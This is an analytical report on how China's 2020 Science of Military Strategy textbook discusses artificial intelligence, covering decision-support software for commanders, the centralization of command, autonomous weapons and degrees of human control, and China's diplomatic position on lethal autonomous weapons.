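# Artificial intelligence, command and the human role in China's Science of Military Strategy (2020)

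## The book, its editor and where it discusses AI

The *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学, *Zhanlüe xue*) is a Chinese textbook on how to plan and conduct war at the highest level. The National Defense University in Beijing, which trains senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published a revised version in August 2020. The 452-page book covers deterrence, crises, war planning, operations and the development of each service. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a small part of it. None of the 25 chapter titles mentions AI, and the passages on it are scattered across chapters by different writers. Foreign readers have still taken an interest in them. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, observed in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021) that PLA analysts had studied military AI for years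 but had only just begun to include it in teaching material of this standing.

### A textbook, not a war plan

The university trains commanders ranked senior colonel (one step below major general) and above, and has used earlier editions of the book in its curriculum. Wuthnow classes the series as doctrinal teaching material, not doctrine itself. China's actual military strategy is set out in its "military strategic guidelines". The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, updates these from time to time but has not published them in recent years. Wuthnow thinks the textbook's writers probably had access to the guidelines or other closed papers and based some of their judgements on them, which would make the book an indirect source on official strategy.

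*In Their Own Words*, a translation series from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, presents the book as a "capstone document" on China's current strategy. CSIS, a Washington think tank, introduces it as an authoritative study reference for senior officers in *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8*, a translation of one chapter. Clay and Lee are more cautious in *Unmasking the Devil in the Details*, their comparison of the 2017 and 2020 texts for the China Aerospace Studies Institute. They warn that the book is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge.

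Clay and Lee think the book is worth close study for two reasons. Designated teams of PLA academics write the text and censors approve it, so it records what was considered politically and theoretically correct at the time. But the PLA has also probably used the series to send messages to Western readers since its first English edition. The book's statements about AI are therefore good evidence of what the PLA was ready to teach and print in 2020. They are poor evidence of what software Chinese command posts use, and some of them may be for show.

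The book is also limited to strategy, and other texts cover the conduct of campaigns and battles. The university's *Science of Campaigns*, which PLA-watchers often cite, last came out in 2006, and Wuthnow described the core texts on campaigns as quite old. A strategy textbook would not normally explain how a Chinese staff officer should use an AI tool.

Citations of the book need a publisher and a year, because two institutions have used the same title. The Academy of Military Sciences, a PLA research institute, published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The National Defense University published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in May 2017 and August 2020. No later edition seems to have reached foreign readers, although more than six years have passed since the 2020 revision and the previous two revisions came after about two and three years.

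### Xiao Tianliang and the drafting team

Xiao Tianliang was a lieutenant general and deputy commandant of the university when he led the work. He was born in Hubei province in 1962, enlisted in 1979 and received his doctorate from the same university in 2000, according to the Wikipedia biography *Xiao Tianliang*. He has spent most of his career in teaching and research. The *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023) lists one naval staff post, as acting deputy chief of staff of the South China Sea Fleet, and a term as head of the university's Strategy Department. His other books cover the control of war, the use of armed forces outside war, and China's military diplomacy. The CV also lists the Politburo's collective study sessions of August 2014 and July 2021, where he evidently lectured. It includes two first prizes for the textbook, one from the PLA and one national.

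He became president of the university in February 2023. A March 2026 copy of the encyclopedia article *Xiao Tianliang* still lists him in that post, by then as a full general. That is weak evidence that he still holds it in December 2026, given the recent turnover among China's generals. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 47 PLA leaders who were full generals in 2022 or rose to that rank later. They classed 41 of them as purged or potentially purged, where "potentially" covers officers who went missing from meetings they should have attended. The count does not establish whether he has been removed.

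One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and a drafting team then coordinated the chapters. Its members were Xiao, who was also chief editor, Major General Lou Yaoliang, and professors Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao of the university's Military Strategy Research Office. Wuthnow finds that the result reads as a coherent whole rather than a series of loosely related essays. Xiao presumably approved the passages on AI, but the shared authorship does not justify quoting them as "Xiao argues."

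### What changed in 2020

The 2020 text closely resembles the 2017 edition. It is ten pages longer and keeps the same three parts, on strategic theory, the handling of crises and wars, and the building of forces, but it adds one chapter, on the joint logistics force. It also contains many small changes. Clay and Lee counted more than 1,200 edits, or between two and three a page. One of them deleted a warning from the 2017 edition that is relevant to reliance on machines.

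Wuthnow picks out the larger additions:

- The chapter on war planning gained a section on wartime political work, meaning the party's efforts to unify its own side's thinking, control the news and break the enemy's resolve.
- The list of major operations grew from eight to ten. The new ones are strategic reconnaissance with early warning, and manoeuvre at sea a long way from home.
- The writers thoroughly revised the chapter on the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that took over the coast guard in 2018.
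- Chapter 13 has a new "basic operational form". The 2017 text had "integrated joint operations"; the 2020 text has "multi-domain integrated joint operations".

The last of these is the most closely connected with AI. It refers to an advanced stage of joint warfare in which all services act as one networked force under unified command. The domains are land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and a "cognitive domain", roughly what people perceive and believe. Coordinating so many domains makes command difficult, and the book introduces decision-support systems (software that analyses information and helps a commander decide) in that context.

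Wuthnow lists six areas in which the revision adds detail, including more references to AI, and he puts political work ahead of AI. He does not regard the revision as a fundamental rethinking of China's strategy.

### From informatization to intelligentization

The editors give AI more prominence than that when they explain why they revised the book. Their first reason, in the postscript (p. 452), is that the form of warfare is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. They also mention the "new era" in military struggle, the recent reforms of the armed forces and the wish to encourage new strategic theory. The postscript also refers to new strategic guidelines, which Wuthnow dates to some time after the party congress of October 2017.

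Informatization (信息化, *xinxihua*) is the earlier and still continuing stage, in which networks and information technology link forces together and shape how they fight. Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the spread of AI and autonomous systems through armed forces and warfare. Chinese usage of the second term can be broader, and China Brief's description also includes robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big-data analysis. An "intelligentized" ship or supply depot in the book therefore does not necessarily involve a computer that makes decisions. The book also predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so the term does not refer to today's language models.

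On page 342, *Science of Military Strategy* sums up the stages in a formula in which mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization is the direction. Mechanization here means equipping a force with vehicles, ships, aircraft and heavy weapons. All three kinds of development go on at the same time, with different roles. Networks have the leading role now, and AI is where the effort should be heading. The word "direction" does not imply that the PLA already considers itself an AI-driven force.

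Chapter 10, on war planning, still prepares officers for "informatized local wars". In Chinese military writing, a local war is limited in area and aims, unlike a general or world war. The chapter's first section, new in 2020, describes a rapid development of military intelligentization but presents it as a change in the features of these wars. Page 185 reads, in Wuthnow's translation: "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". ("Informationized" is his spelling of "informatized".)

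The book is not entirely consistent on this. The section on political work in the same chapter refers to "informationized and intelligentized" wars together, in a passage on how enemy psychological warfare and attempts to induce defections have intensified. The postscript describes a shift in the form of war itself, which is a stronger claim than a growth of features. Different people wrote these passages, which may fully explain the inconsistency. Chapter 10 is better evidence than the postscript of what the PLA was planning for in 2020, because the chapter is about planning, whereas a postscript is written to justify a new edition.

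### Where AI appears

The main passages are these.

| Place in the book | Subject of the chapter | What bears on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 9, section 6 (pp. 174–180) | Military struggle in new domains | The main discussion of military AI, with unmanned systems as the chief example |
| Chapter 10, section 1 (p. 185) | War planning | Intelligent features of informatized local wars |
| Chapter 13 (new basic form of operations, pp. 264–267) | Operational guidance | Joint operations across domains, and the command they require |
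| Chapter 16 | General guidance for building forces | Intelligentization as an aim of force development |
| Chapters on the services and on logistics (for the navy, p. 367) | Building each force | "Intelligentized" equipment, and unmanned and intelligent support |

Section 6 of Chapter 9 takes up seven pages, about one and a half per cent of the book. AI appears there as one of several new fields of military competition. Space and cyber forces each have a full chapter in the third part as well, but AI does not.

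The third part has more references to AI, but most are less detailed. Wuthnow found that most of the service chapters now include intelligentization as a requirement for new capabilities. In the navy chapter, which is typical, the 2017 section on equipment dealt with mechanized and informatized systems, while the rewritten version calls for progress in research and development on "intelligentized equipment". The new logistics chapter likewise requires unmanned and intelligent support. These passages cover what to build or buy, but not how a commander would use such equipment or how much a machine might decide without a commander. Counting the word "intelligentized" across the book would therefore greatly overstate how much it discusses AI in command.

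### The English text

The China Aerospace Studies Institute produced the English version of the whole book by running the Chinese through an automated translation engine and then cleaning up the output. The translation is good enough for following an argument but unreliable on single words, most of all "intelligence".

Chinese has separate words for two meanings of the English word "intelligence". *Zhineng* is the capacity to think, as in "artificial intelligence", and *qingbao* is information about an enemy. The ending *-hua* in *zhinenghua* works like "-ization" and marks a process. The machine translation often turns "military intelligentization" into "military intelligence", which loses the process and which any English-speaking officer will take to mean the work of spies and analysts. On page 185, for example, Wuthnow's own translation from the Chinese refers to the "rapid development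 of military intelligentization". If "military intelligence" replaced that term, the sentence would seem to be about better espionage.

Searching the English text for "intelligence" does not help much in finding the discussion of AI, because the word can also refer to spying and only the context shows which is meant. The 2020 edition has a new section on intelligence in the spying sense (pages 217 to 219), which covers strategic reconnaissance and how to collect, process and distribute its findings.

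Other terms are also inconsistent or misleading. The senior leader who guides a war is called a "war director" in some places and a "war instructor" or "strategic director" in others, so a reader could easily take one role for three. Decision-support software is called an "auxiliary decision-making system", which sounds like a machine that makes lesser decisions, but the term means software that helps a person make decisions.

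Parts of the English translation can be checked against the Chinese. Wuthnow's own translations of the key phrases on pages 185 and 452 show that the Chinese terms there are *xinxihua* and *zhinenghua*, and CSIS offers Chapter 8 in Chinese and English side by side. Neither source covers the seven pages of Chapter 9, section 6. A fine distinction in the English there, such as between "assisting" and "replacing" a commander, may come from the machine translation and needs checking against the Chinese before it is used to support an argument.

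## AI as an aid to commanders, and the speed of decision

Chapter 13 argues that commanders need an intelligent decision-support system (pp. 266 and 282) because a joint operation produces more information than a staff can absorb, and the situation changes faster than people can follow. The system should store the staff's "collective wisdom" in software and hardware, and the commander would use it to make decisions (p. 278). *Science of Military Strategy* favors faster decisions on the grounds that a shorter decision cycle makes victory more certain (p. 265).

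The Science of Military Strategy makes this argument briefly and does not specify the kind of software. Engineers could build such a system from rules that experienced officers write down, or train it to find patterns in data from exercises. The phrase "collective wisdom" sounds more like the first approach, but it is too vague to be certain.

The *Science of Military Strategy* also calls for these systems to serve "military democracy" (军事民主, *junshi minzhu*), an old PLA practice of group consultation that does not involve elections (p. 278). Officers, and in small units ordinary soldiers, discuss how to carry out a task and advise the commander, who then decides and gives the order. Under Mao Zedong's 1948 directive on democracy in the army, front-line companies were to hold meetings on how to capture an enemy position.

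Consultation takes time, which makes it harder to meet a demand for faster decisions. Stored wisdom is one way around this delay, although *Science of Military Strategy* does not put it in those terms. The staff can do much of its thinking in peacetime, and the commander can call up the results in seconds. But software built from earlier plans may miss that the present case is unlike anything the staff planned for, which a staff officer in a live meeting can point out.

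### From command automation to AlphaGo

The PLA began computerizing command long before it took an interest in AI. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, dates the start to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project in the Second Artillery, the missile force. The Central Military Commission extended the work to the rest of the PLA in 1978. The early systems were fragmented and the services could not easily share information through them, so in the early 2000s the General Staff pushed for common standards and an "integrated command platform". Such systems mainly carry and display information, while a decision-support system is also supposed to help commanders decide.

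A Go match in March 2016 did much to turn the PLA's attention to that further step. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. *数字化*, Kania's 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, reports that the PLA held several high-level meetings about the match. One was a workshop on what it meant for the intelligentization of command and decision-making, and the journal *China Military Science* published a summary that April. Influential strategists took AlphaGo's win as proof that a machine could do analysis and planning as complex as war requires. In August the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for using AI in command and decision-making as part of a new joint command system.

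Go, however, is a poor model of the problem in Chapter 13. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise on millions of games. A joint commander works from late, partial and sometimes false reports, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Its researchers hope simulation can partly make up for this. According to *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, a US institute that studies Asia, better simulations would train troops who lack combat experience and generate training data for an eventual AI "command brain".

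PLA writers also studied a closer precedent, Deep Green, a 2000s programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its designers wanted software that would predict how a battle might develop, evaluate the commander's options and estimate the effect of each decision during the fighting. Chapter 13 recommends something similar. This is less ambitious than what some PLA authors were considering by then. Yuan Yi, for example, had published an article in January 2017 titled "Will Artificial Intelligence Command Future Wars?"

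Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 edition makes intelligentized warfare the dominant paradigm of future conflict and institutionalizes the idea of using machine intelligence and human-machine collaboration to gain a "decision advantage". Pages 265, 266 and 282 partly support the point about decisions, because they present faster decisions and intelligent decision support as parts of the same argument. The claim about a dominant paradigm goes too far, since pages 185 and 342 still put informatization first.

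### Fast decisions and slow escalation

A decision cycle is the time a side needs to notice something, understand it, decide and act. PLA writers often use the American version, the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. If one side needs 20 minutes for a cycle and the other needs an hour, the faster side can act three times for each action by its opponent, and the opponent will keep giving orders for a situation that no longer exists. *Science of Military Strategy* adds that the side that seizes the first opportunity gains the initiative and forces the enemy to react (pp. 279–280).

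Some PLA thinkers have extended this logic to a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. The Strategy Bridge article raised the possibility that a person in the decision loop would then become a liability. Chapter 13's argument for speed does not go nearly this far, because the software it describes helps a commander who still makes the decisions.

The *Science of Military Strategy* also says that escalation must be cautious and gradual (pp. 256–257), and it tells commanders to slow the tempo of operations when the situation requires it (p. 287).

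These demands are partly compatible. A commander can decide quickly without acting quickly, and one who understands the situation early has more time to wait. This fits well with page 287, which treats tempo as something to control, whether by speeding up or slowing down. The demands can also apply to different people. The war director decides whether to widen a war, while the operational commander decides how to beat an enemy force within the existing limits. The commander could therefore move fast within limits that the war director raises slowly.

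This division of labour is an inference, though, and it fails when a single strike is both a battlefield opportunity and an escalation. An attack on an early-warning radar is most valuable if it comes first, before the enemy has dispersed its forces, but that is also when it is most likely to turn a crisis into a war. Science of Military Strategy gives no rule for choosing between its passage on first opportunity, which supports striking, and its passage on escalation, which supports holding back.

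The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* also leaves open whether a decision-support system should take escalation into account. The system's designers would have to decide this deliberately. Software that ranked options only by speed and the chance of a hit would tend to rank an early strike first, because it would not measure the political cost.

### Does AI centralize command?

Ben Noon and Chris Bassler make the best-developed version of the centralization argument in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, a commentary from CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. They argue that the PLA's plans for AI aim at "a highly centralized, and consequently potentially vulnerable, decision-making process". They recommend that the US military study how to attack that process, and they think "mission command", which leaves subordinates free to choose how they carry out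 a task, could give American forces an edge. Their evidence comes from Chinese theorists whose writings they describe as not authoritative. The textbook has more official standing, so it is a useful test of their claim.

It supports the claim only in part. Unified command is built into multi-domain integrated joint operations, and page 278 requires command authority to continue without interruption. But page 267 also allows some task-based command, which resembles mission command in that the superior sets the task and the subordinate works out the method. None of these passages presents AI as a reason to move authority upwards or downwards.

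The PLA's habits are better evidence for centralization. The Strategy Bridge article describes "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥, *yueji zhihui*), in which a senior officer bypasses intermediate levels and directly commands a unit or even a weapon system. Information technology made this worse by letting senior officers reach further down. AI could do the same on a larger scale, because a headquarters with good software can follow many more units at once. Eight years later, Kania gave a more mixed picture. She found that the PLA balances unified command at the strategic level against commanders' "subjective initiative", meaning their own judgement and drive in an uncertain situation. She also found that the theatre commands, the regional joint headquarters, appear to train for both.

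But software could also give battalions more independence. A battalion staff with a good decision-support system needs less help from above. A superior who can see what the battalion sees may also be more willing to leave it alone, though that depends more on trust than on the software.

Centralization slows decisions, a problem Chapter 13 does not discuss. Suppose that staff work on a decision takes 50 minutes and approval from a higher headquarters takes another 30. Software that cuts the staff work to 10 minutes reduces the whole cycle from 80 minutes to 40, three quarters of which is approval. Further improvements to the software could save at most 10 more minutes. If the PLA wanted the short cycle on page 265, it would at some point have to let lower commanders make more of the decisions, so the sentence about task-based command on page 267 is more important than its length suggests.

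A centralized system can still be resilient. The PLA has an extensive underground fibre-optic network, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio, so an enemy would find it hard to cut off a headquarters. Kania judges that the PLA's command systems have more resilience and redundancy than the American and NATO models they drew on. But extra links don't protect a headquarters from bad information. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, argues that PLA officers already filter their reports to suit their superiors. False information will have wider effects as one headquarters makes more of the decisions.

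The prediction that AI will make PLA command more centralized is therefore plausible, but it is based on the PLA's command culture, not on this book. The prediction that command will become more vulnerable is weaker, at least for physical attack.

### An invented example: a moving ship

A shorter decision cycle helps a commander because a target has less time to move. In an example invented for this report, a coastal radar and a drone both report an unidentified warship heading for a strait at 30 kilometres an hour during a crisis. If the commander decides within 10 minutes, the ship can be at most 5 kilometres from its reported position, within an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 40 minutes it can be up to 20 kilometres away, and the area is sixteen times larger, at about 1,257 square kilometres.

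The table sets out, step by step, the case for using AI in the command post. In the first row, "network information system" is the book's term for the linked sensors, communications, command posts and weapons that joint operations depend on.

| Step | The machine's part | The commander's part | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reports arrive | The network information system carries them; pp. 217–219 cover the collection, processing and distribution of reconnaissance findings | None yet | What to do if the radar and the drone disagree |
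| The command post makes sense of them | Decision-support software helps with the volume and pace of information (pp. 266, 282) | Studies the resulting picture | How sure the software must be, and whether it shows its doubts |
| Options take shape: shadow, warn, jam or strike | The software supplies the staff's stored "collective wisdom" (p. 278) | Weighs the options and consults the staff | Whether the software lists options or recommends one |
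| Decision | Support only | Decides quickly (p. 265), with caution about escalation (pp. 256–257) | Which demand comes first, and when to refer the matter upwards |
| Order | The network carries it | Gives a destroyer captain the task, perhaps leaving him the method (p. 267) | Whether software may ever send such an order itself |
| The warship turns away | Sensors report the change | May slow the tempo (p. 287); command must continue even if a link fails (p. 278) | Whether the software should warn that the reason for the order has gone |

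Most of the machine's work is in the first three rows, and most of the time savings would come from there too. The hardest question, whether to fire on a ship in a crisis, is in the fourth row, where the text gives the commander two instructions that are in tension.

The third row matters because a commander who chooses freely from four options has still not considered a fifth that the software left out. PLA staff manuals or software specifications may settle such details, but an officer who had read only this book would not know how far to rely on the system's advice.

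### What the PLA has ordered since

Purchasing documents show what the PLA has tried to obtain since the book appeared. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for decision-support systems at every level, from interpreting world events to choosing targets.

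Some of the systems would support strategic decisions by collecting news, social media posts and business data, displaying major events on a map, and predicting unrest, political tension or natural disasters. At least one request was for software to help operational commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". These uses go beyond Chapter 13, where the commander's problem is too much information about an operation already under way. They could also affect escalation. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders rely on AI to interpret foreign events, established methods of signalling and crisis management may not work as expected.

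Other requests are closer to the example of the moving ship. One was for a system to automatically match intelligence from several sources by the target's location. Another was for a system to simultaneously control more than 80 airborne assets at distances of over 200 miles. Such a system would let a single command post direct a large force, and Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can centralize command. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from ETO, a data project at CSET, describes a later request for a command-and-control system for groups of unmanned vehicles. The system would use a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

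Outside analysts describe somewhat different motives from those in the book, which treats the staff's wisdom as worth storing (p. 278). Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. NBR also suggests that, if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership might turn to AI in command as a safeguard against disloyalty. Recent purges make that more credible. A Royal Australian Air Force commentary argues that China is relying on AI to make up for the commanders it has removed, although Chinese military publications consistently reserve the final decision for a human commander. These motives may coexist with the book's, since a textbook for senior officers was unlikely to discuss its readers' failings.

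The requests are evidence of demand but provide little evidence of what works. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments and prototypes. The collection excludes classified projects, which presumably include the most important command systems. The documents are no longer online, and CSET withheld the individual citations because of their sensitivity, so outsiders cannot easily check the findings.

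Even successful prototypes would not by themselves form the joint system that Chapter 13 calls for. The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization. If separate units make many small purchases, the resulting systems could have the same problem as the early command systems, which worked individually but could not share information. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and found that the writers expected significant advantages from AI, including in decision-making, but acknowledged risks such as malfunctions and biased data.

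There is much less evidence of systems in use. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), an article on a technology news site, says that the PLA has "reportedly" deployed an AI agent to support battalion-level decisions. The figure in its headline is a 43 per cent advantage over human commanders in decision speed. This second-hand report is weak evidence of deployment. The figure also measures only speed, which is of little use to a commander who does not know how often the agent is right.

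## Autonomous weapons and the division of work between people and machines

Chapter 13 describes software that advises a commander, while Section 6 of Chapter 9 (pp. 174–180) covers machines that do the fighting. Section 6 makes the much bolder forecast that intelligent combat systems will become "the dominant force on the battlefield" (p. 176).

### The evidence for the forecast

*Science of Military Strategy* relies on three figures from foreign armed forces. According to the chapter, US drones carried out about a third of the air strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. Israeli drones flew about half of the air force's missions in 2006, the year of Israel's war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The number of Russian drones rose tenfold from 2011 to 2016.

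None of the figures is Chinese, which is typical of PLA writing on the subject. Kania (2020) found that scholars at the National Defense University and other leading PLA institutions study American strategy and capabilities closely to inform their own assessments. They also expect intelligent weapons to play an increasingly important, if not decisive, role in future war, so the forecast on page 176 was not unusual for its time.

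The figures support it only weakly. They measure different things: a share of strikes, a share of missions and the growth of a stock. A mission may consist of filming a road for an hour, and a tenfold rise from a small base can still leave a small force. The American and Israeli drones also flew against enemies with little air defence, whereas the PLA has to plan for opponents who can shoot drones down and jam their radio links.

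The larger problem is that these were mostly remotely controlled aircraft. A crew on the ground flew the American Predator and Reaper by satellite link and released their weapons. The figures therefore show that armed forces were taking people out of the cockpit, but not that machines were choosing what to attack.

The war in Ukraine has since provided better evidence for the forecast than the book had. By many estimates, drones now cause most of the casualties there, although people still steer most of them by radio or fibre-optic cable.

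Section 6 also lists advantages of intelligent systems, including that machines carry out commands in full. Unlike soldiers, they do not become afraid, exhausted or unwilling. PLA newspapers published similar arguments. Iida's 2022 survey from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, cites two writers who valued unmanned equipment because it can work in extreme heat and cold, without oxygen, and in toxic or radioactive places. This advantage comes from having nobody on board, so remotely controlled robots have it too.

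Perfect obedience is a less clear advantage. It helps when an operator orders a drone to hit one particular truck. But if the order is to destroy the vehicles in a valley, the drone has to decide what counts as a vehicle, and an ambulance may fit the description. The more a weapon decides for itself, the more the outcome depends on how well someone has specified the command. The phrase "without falling short" also comes from the machine translation.

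### Unmanned, autonomous and intelligent

Section 6 tends to conflate three properties that a weapon can have separately. An unmanned system has no person on board. An autonomous system can carry out some task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person directing it at the time. An intelligent system uses AI, for example software that has learned to recognize tanks from pictures.

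A Reaper drone is unmanned but does not choose its targets. An old-fashioned contact mine is unmanned and, in a crude way, autonomous, since it explodes when any ship touches it, but it contains no AI. A crewed fighter may carry AI that identifies enemy radars while the pilot makes every decision to fire.

In the 1990s China bought from Israel the Harpy, a small drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives onto the source without an operator approving the particular radar. The Harpy is far more autonomous than a Reaper, but it is not more intelligent in the modern sense because it follows fairly simple rules.

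Section 6 moves from unmanned aircraft in past wars to intelligent systems in future ones. That step needs separate justification, and two reasons could support it. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, which leaves the drone useless if it cannot decide anything alone. One person also cannot steer hundreds of drones at once. This second reason is prominent in the PLA's press, where writers described swarms (large groups of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves) as self-organizing and able to continue after losing some drones. Both reasons support giving machines more autonomy, but they do not settle whether a machine should choose whom to kill.

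### Three degrees of human control

Specialists usually describe control over a weapon by the position of a person in its cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- **In the loop:** the weapon waits until a person approves each attack.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets without a person who can intervene in time.

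Neither the forecast on page 176 nor the claim about carrying out commands makes this distinction, so both could apply to a remotely piloted aircraft or to a swarm that hunts for targets without human control. An officer who took the forecast as guidance would know that the PLA should want many such systems, but not how much autonomy to give them.

The omission does little harm for a reconnaissance drone. The drone may choose its own route and which ships to photograph, and a person can still study the pictures before anyone acts. A mistake wastes time or loses an aircraft, but it could do more harm if the drone strays into foreign airspace during a crisis or its report feeds directly into another weapon.

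This distinction matters much more for a drone that carries a warhead and picks its own target. With a person in the loop, the drone sends back a picture of a suspected missile launcher and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, it shows the operator the target and dives unless the operator cancels within, say, 20 seconds. With the person out of the loop, it dives without any input from an operator. The aircraft, warhead and recognition software could be identical in all three cases, and changing the settings would switch the weapon from one to another. All three would also count equally towards a force in which intelligent systems are "dominant".

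When a ship defends itself against missiles, its crew may not have time to approve each shot. If a missile skims the sea at 700 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away, it will hit in about 36 seconds. If the ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and must fire at least 15 seconds before impact, the crew has 11 seconds to decide. Four missiles arriving together would leave less than three seconds for each. A supervisor could formally veto a shot but would rarely have grounds to do so. The main human decisions come earlier, when the captain chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode, which direction it will cover, and what kinds of object it may fire at.

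The book's competing demands for speed and for caution about escalation both apply here. Other PLA writers have dealt with this case directly.

### What comes from the book and what comes from other writers

Yuan Yun and two colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences made the clearest proposal in *PLA Daily* in April 2019, sixteen months before the textbook appeared. As Iida summarizes it, they divided command into three levels. At the tactical level, an intelligent system should receive command authority for air defence, missile defence and network defence, because people react too slowly. People should still command directly when a tactical action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. At the campaign level, commanders could hand over part of the planning, task assignment and target selection. At the strategic level, AI should only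 assist, and people should keep control over when fighting starts and ends and over weapons that could cause mass casualties.

An officer could use this scheme to decide all the cases above, although "complex environment" is a large exception, since most battlefields are complex. But the scheme is not the textbook's. Iida cites the Academy's 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* and draws most of his evidence from newspaper and journal articles by officers, academics and defence engineers. His essay is a good guide to the debate around the 2020 book, but it doesn't show what the book says.

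The table separates the ideas that foreign accounts most often attribute to the PLA as a whole.

| Idea | Closest passage in the 2020 textbook | Who states it outright |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most of the fighting | Intelligent systems as the "dominant force" (p. 176) | The textbook; also Li Fenglei and colleagues, engineers at a state aerospace company (2018) |
| People leave the front and direct the war from the rear | The same forecast, which assigns people no particular place | Li Fenglei and colleagues |
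| People and machines decide jointly | Software that supports a commander's decision (pp. 266, 278, 282) | Xu Chunlei and colleagues in *PLA Daily* (2020) |
| Machines receive authority to fire in air and missile defence | A general preference for fast decisions (p. 265) | Yuan Yun and colleagues (2019) |
| Crewed fighters lead groups of drones | All services acting as one networked force (pp. 264–267) | Theorists whom CSBA reviewed |

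"Joint" decisions go further than decision support. Xu and colleagues contrasted today's command systems, which they called external tools of the human brain, with a future "command brain" that would merge with the brain itself. Two other writers in *PLA Daily*, Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao, expected people and unmanned forces to go from being master and servant to being partners. The advantage listed in Section 6, that a machine carries out commands without falling short, fits the older relationship of master and servant.

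Mayer is therefore only partly right to treat human-machine collaboration as central to the book. Chapter 13 supports him if collaboration means decision support, but the cited passages do not support him if it means shared authority. He cites the book as a whole, without page numbers, so readers cannot trace his claim to a particular chapter. He also says that the 2020 edition "opens the door to speculation" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. He cites a Chinese article from 2024 for the view that such AI would be an extension of intelligentization and not an ethical dilemma.

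Li Minghai, of the National Defense University's National Security College, wrote in January 2019 that advances in neural networks might eventually let AI make strategic decisions with no human involvement. His colleagues on the textbook presumably knew of such views but still described a system that helps a commander. They may have disagreed with him or thought such a prediction unsuitable for a textbook.

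Iida found at least three Chinese terms in use for shared human-machine decisions, which he took as a sign that Chinese writers had no consensus on the division of roles. They agreed much more that unmanned systems would take the lead in combat. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), which surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020, likewise reports that the PLA imagines a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Page 176 of the *Science of Military Strategy* therefore reflects a widely held opinion, and the questions it leaves open are ones on which PLA writers disagreed.

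The press discussed human-machine teaming in combat, as opposed to the command post, more concretely. One article that Iida cites proposed that drones fly ahead of crewed patrol aircraft at sea to find and track enemy vessels. Losing a drone would matter much less than losing a crewed early-warning aircraft. Other drones would jam enemy electronics, act as decoys or relay communications. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, connects such teaming with system confrontation, the view that the better-linked force wins. According to the publication, the PLA wants people, algorithms and autonomous systems to work together to paralyse an opponent's whole network.

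### China's position on autonomous weapons

Chinese diplomats have drawn a line that Section 6 leaves undrawn, though they drew it in an unusual place. In April 2018 China submitted a paper to the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It gave five basic characteristics of such a weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
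- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expected.

In the same month, China expressed support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, because commanders have no use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of the target. It would not cover the drone with a cancel button or the ship's automatic defences.

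A second Chinese paper, in 2022, divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It defined the unacceptable ones by essentially the same characteristics as in 2018. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. This comes close to accepting that a person on the loop is enough, but it doesn't specify how much time that person must have to intervene, which was also the difficulty with the ship.

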